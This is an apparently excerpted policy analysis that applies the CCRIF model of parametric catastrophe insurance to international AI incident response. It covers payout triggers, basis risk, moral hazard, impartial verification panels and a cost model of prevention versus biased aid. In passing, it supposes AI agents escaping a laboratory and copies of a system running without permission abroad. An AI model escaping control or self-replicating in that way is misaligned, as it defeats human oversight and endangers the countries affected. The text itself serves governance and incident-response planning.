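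Under the method described in CCRIF (2015), the fund takes a storm's track and strength from the US National Hurricane Center, or an earthquake's size and position from the US Geological Survey. A computer model estimates the wind or shaking in each square kilometre and applies it to a list of government assets whose value the fund set beforehand. If the modelled loss reaches the level in the country's contract, the fund pays without anyone inspecting the damage, normally within 14 days. Governments must report within six months how they used the money, according to CCRIF (2024), but they need no approved plan to receive it.

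Jamaica benefited from this speed after Hurricane Melissa in October 2025. Three days after the storm crossed the island, CCRIF (2025) announced a payout of $70.8 million. It added $21.1 million for rainfall a few days later. The World Bank (2025) reported that Jamaica's catastrophe bond paid its full $150 million after an outside firm, AIR Worldwide, confirmed that the storm's central pressure and path met the terms. The three payments came to about 3% of the roughly $8.8 billion of physical damage.

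CCRIF says its method is less exposed to moral hazard because the payout does not depend on what a government does to reduce the damage after the policy starts. Suppose Jamaica spends $1 million on stronger school roofs and avoids $5 million of damage. An ordinary insurer would then pay less, but CCRIF would pay the same, so Jamaica would keep the whole saving. The government also could not raise the payout by inflating its losses.

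The drawback is basis risk, the chance that the payout won't match the loss. After Hurricane Beryl in 2024, Jamaica received $26.6 million from CCRIF but nothing from its catastrophe bond, because the storm's air pressure had not fallen far enough. Malawi at first received nothing from the African scheme for a severe drought in 2016, because the scheme's model assumed that farmers grew a slower-ripening maize than most had planted. The insurer paid about $8 million only after a long review. Muir-Wood (2017), in *The Politics of Basis Risk*, warned that such failures could make governments leave a pool and even cause it to collapse. According to a CCRIF presentation, CCRIF has since offered a minimum payment for some storms and earthquakes that fall short of the contract's threshold.

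For AI, the method has a more basic limitation. Hurricanes strike whether or not Jamaica takes precautions, but an AI incident may happen because the source state's precautions failed. A fixed payment to that state would still make each incident cheaper for it, and so weaken its reason to prevent one. CCRIF's protection against moral hazard would work much better for the other countries that an incident reaches. Kenya could do little to stop an agent from escaping from an American laboratory, much as Jamaica can't stop a hurricane. It would receive the same payment whether or not it had backed up its hospital records, so it would keep the full benefit of backing them up.

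### What might replace wind speed

Wind speed makes a good trigger because outsiders can measure it, the government cannot change it, and decades of storms show how much damage it does. AI incidents have no comparable measure. Outsiders usually cannot see the evidence, and the harm depends on the target. OpenAI's agents reached little customer data in thousands of actions against Hugging Face, whereas a few commands to the right machine might shut down a city's water supply. There is also no history from which to estimate damage. Muir-Wood thought even the 35 years of data behind the African drought model were uncomfortably few.

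The computing power used to train a model can at least be measured. Scholefield and colleagues found treaty proposals that would regulate models with thresholds ranging from 10²¹ to 10²⁵ training operations. Training compute is a rough guide to what a model might be able to do, so it could determine which developers must meet safety conditions, but it cannot show that an incident has happened.

Harm is the more obvious trigger for help. The highest level of the severity scale in *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a survey of 272 experts, is more than a million deaths or $100 billion in losses. A containment team that waited for that much harm would arrive far too late.

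British insurers have come closer to a workable measure for cyberattacks. They set up the Cyber Monitoring Centre, which rates events from one to five by their financial impact and the number of British organisations affected (techUK, *Cyber Monitoring Centre Launched*, 2025). In June 2025 it rated the attacks on the retailers Marks & Spencer and Co-op as category two, with losses of £270 million to £440 million. The Institute for Security and Technology's *A Category Three Cyber Hurricane* suggests that the scale could determine when reinsurance, or even a government guarantee, applies. The rating came about two months after the attacks, however, which is soon enough to decide compensation but too late to help with containment. The scale also measures losses rather than the strength of the attack, so a country with good defences would score lower and receive less.

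A loss of control could serve as an earlier signal. *AI threats to national security can be countered through an incident regime* (2025) explains that American nuclear operators must report many failures that harm nobody. In 2024 one operator notified the regulator because a plant's secondary containment had not worked for eight hours. Under an AI agreement, states might similarly send containment help once investigators find copies of a developer's system running without permission in two other countries. Those countries could confirm this themselves, so the source state could not invent the incident or easily hide it. For an engineered virus, the signal might be laboratory-confirmed cases in two countries.

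Any fixed rule creates an incentive to work around it. The 2025 paper proposes that companies file safety claims with the government, and acknowledges that they would make as few claims as possible to have fewer incidents to report. A government trying to avoid attention could describe one large attack as several small ones. EU rules for financial firms address this by adding together incidents with the same root cause, according to *Designing escalation criteria for international AI incident response* (2026). The same paper found no earlier work testing such criteria against real incidents, so negotiators would have little idea how often a trigger would misfire.

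A clear trigger for help would encourage a government to report early if it knew its incident qualified, but a government whose incident fell just short would have nothing to gain from reporting, even though that might be the best time to help. States could reduce this problem by setting a low threshold for help with containment and a high one for financial aid.

### A neutral body to decide

Someone still has to apply the triggers. AIR Worldwide could settle Jamaica's claim quickly because the bond's terms were precise and the evidence was public. CCRIF can rely on American storm data because American forecasters gain nothing from a Caribbean payout. American officials would have a stake in the outcome of an AI incident involving an American developer, as would Chinese officials if the developer were Chinese.

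An international panel of engineers might be more impartial, and the fairness of United Nations disaster aid offers some support for trying one. It would strengthen prevention only indirectly, by making conditions believable. The panel would also need the developer's logs, because without such evidence it could only choose whose account to believe. Britain's experience in 2026 showed how quickly a supplier's government can interrupt access.

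Members may also disagree about the panel's purpose. The African scheme has a board of government officials, who focus on development, and a board of finance experts, who focus on keeping the insurer solvent. e-Pact reported that the two boards disagreed over how to resolve the Malawi failure. Countries that build AI systems and countries that mostly suffer from them could split in the same way during an emergency, when every hour matters.

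The powers of such a body would affect how soon governments asked it for help. Scholefield and colleagues want a network of safety institutes to audit developers and pause development when the risk is unacceptable. This could strengthen prevention considerably, but if the same network also received requests for help, a government might not report an incident for fear that the network would halt work at its leading laboratory. International aviation rules require states to investigate near-misses without assigning blame, and an AI agreement could likewise separate the people who confirm an incident from those who can impose penalties for it.

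### Which harm is larger

The budget model can be used to measure reduced prevention and biased help in the same unit, expected worldwide loss per year. In the earlier invented example, an incident costs the world $1,000 billion, containment help averts $200 billion of this and saves the source state $15 billion, and k is $1 billion. Suppose also that bias leads suppliers to withhold the help in a quarter of cases.

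For a government that counts $500 billion of losses, the promise raises the yearly chance of an incident from 1/500, or 0.200%, to 1/485, or 0.206%. Each incident costs the world $800 billion even with help, so the loss from reduced prevention is

(1/485 − 1/500) × $800 billion ≈ $0.05 billion a year

Withheld help costs the world $200 billion in each affected incident, so the loss from bias is

1/485 × 1/4 × $200 billion ≈ $0.10 billion a year

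If ministers count only $50 billion, the chance rises from 1/50 to 1/35, and the same two steps give

(1/35 − 1/50) × $800 billion ≈ $6.9 billion a year

1/35 × 1/4 × $200 billion ≈ $1.4 billion a year

Bias is twice as costly as reduced prevention when the government is far-sighted, but reduced prevention is almost five times as costly as bias when it is short-sighted. Which harm is larger depends on how much of the loss the government counts. With these figures, the two harms are equal when S is $240 billion. That threshold would fall to $120 billion if suppliers withheld help in half of all cases, and rise to $600 billion if they withheld it in a tenth.

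We can use the same method to see when conditions are worth having. Suppose an agreement made each government keep its prevention budget at the level it would have chosen without the promise, but the judges refused help in a quarter of cases through error or favouritism.

| Counted loss (S) | No promise | Promise without conditions | Conditions, judged perfectly | Conditions, help refused in a quarter of cases |
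|---|---|---|---|---|
| $500 billion | $2.00 billion | $1.65 billion | $1.60 billion | $1.70 billion |
| $50 billion | $20.0 billion | $22.9 billion | $16.0 billion | $17.0 billion |

With the short-sighted government, even badly judged conditions are much better than none. With the far-sighted government, they do net harm unless the judges refuse help in fewer than about one case in eight.

People who worry most about manipulation would say that the comparison understates their case. It counts withheld help but not the concessions that suppliers might demand or the warnings that rivals would ignore. It also adds up dollars, so a disaster in a poor country that nobody favours barely affects the total. And every condition gives a supplier another respectable reason to refuse.

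Those who worry most about prevention would reply that ministers who count a tenth of their country's losses are more realistic than ministers who count them all. They could add that governments take more care when help is unreliable, because they may have to go without it. If the short-sighted government knew that help would come only three times in four, it would count on $11.25 billion instead of $15 billion, and the expected worldwide loss would be $21.9 billion instead of $22.9 billion, which is still worse than making no promise.

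Containment help also protects the helpers, though both replies treat help as a favour to the source state. The losses helpers would suffer without it make a threat to refuse help hard to believe, but they are also a good reason to offer that help unconditionally. A week spent arguing over whether the source state had kept up its inspections could cause the helpers far greater losses than better inspections would have prevented.

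Critics can accept this and still want conditions before and after the emergency. Helpers would contain the incident first, then bill the state where it began, inspect the developer and suspend any right to compensation until the state had fixed its rules. Such penalties would work on a small state that depends on foreign models, but the United States or China could ignore them, and an incident is more likely to start in one of those two countries.
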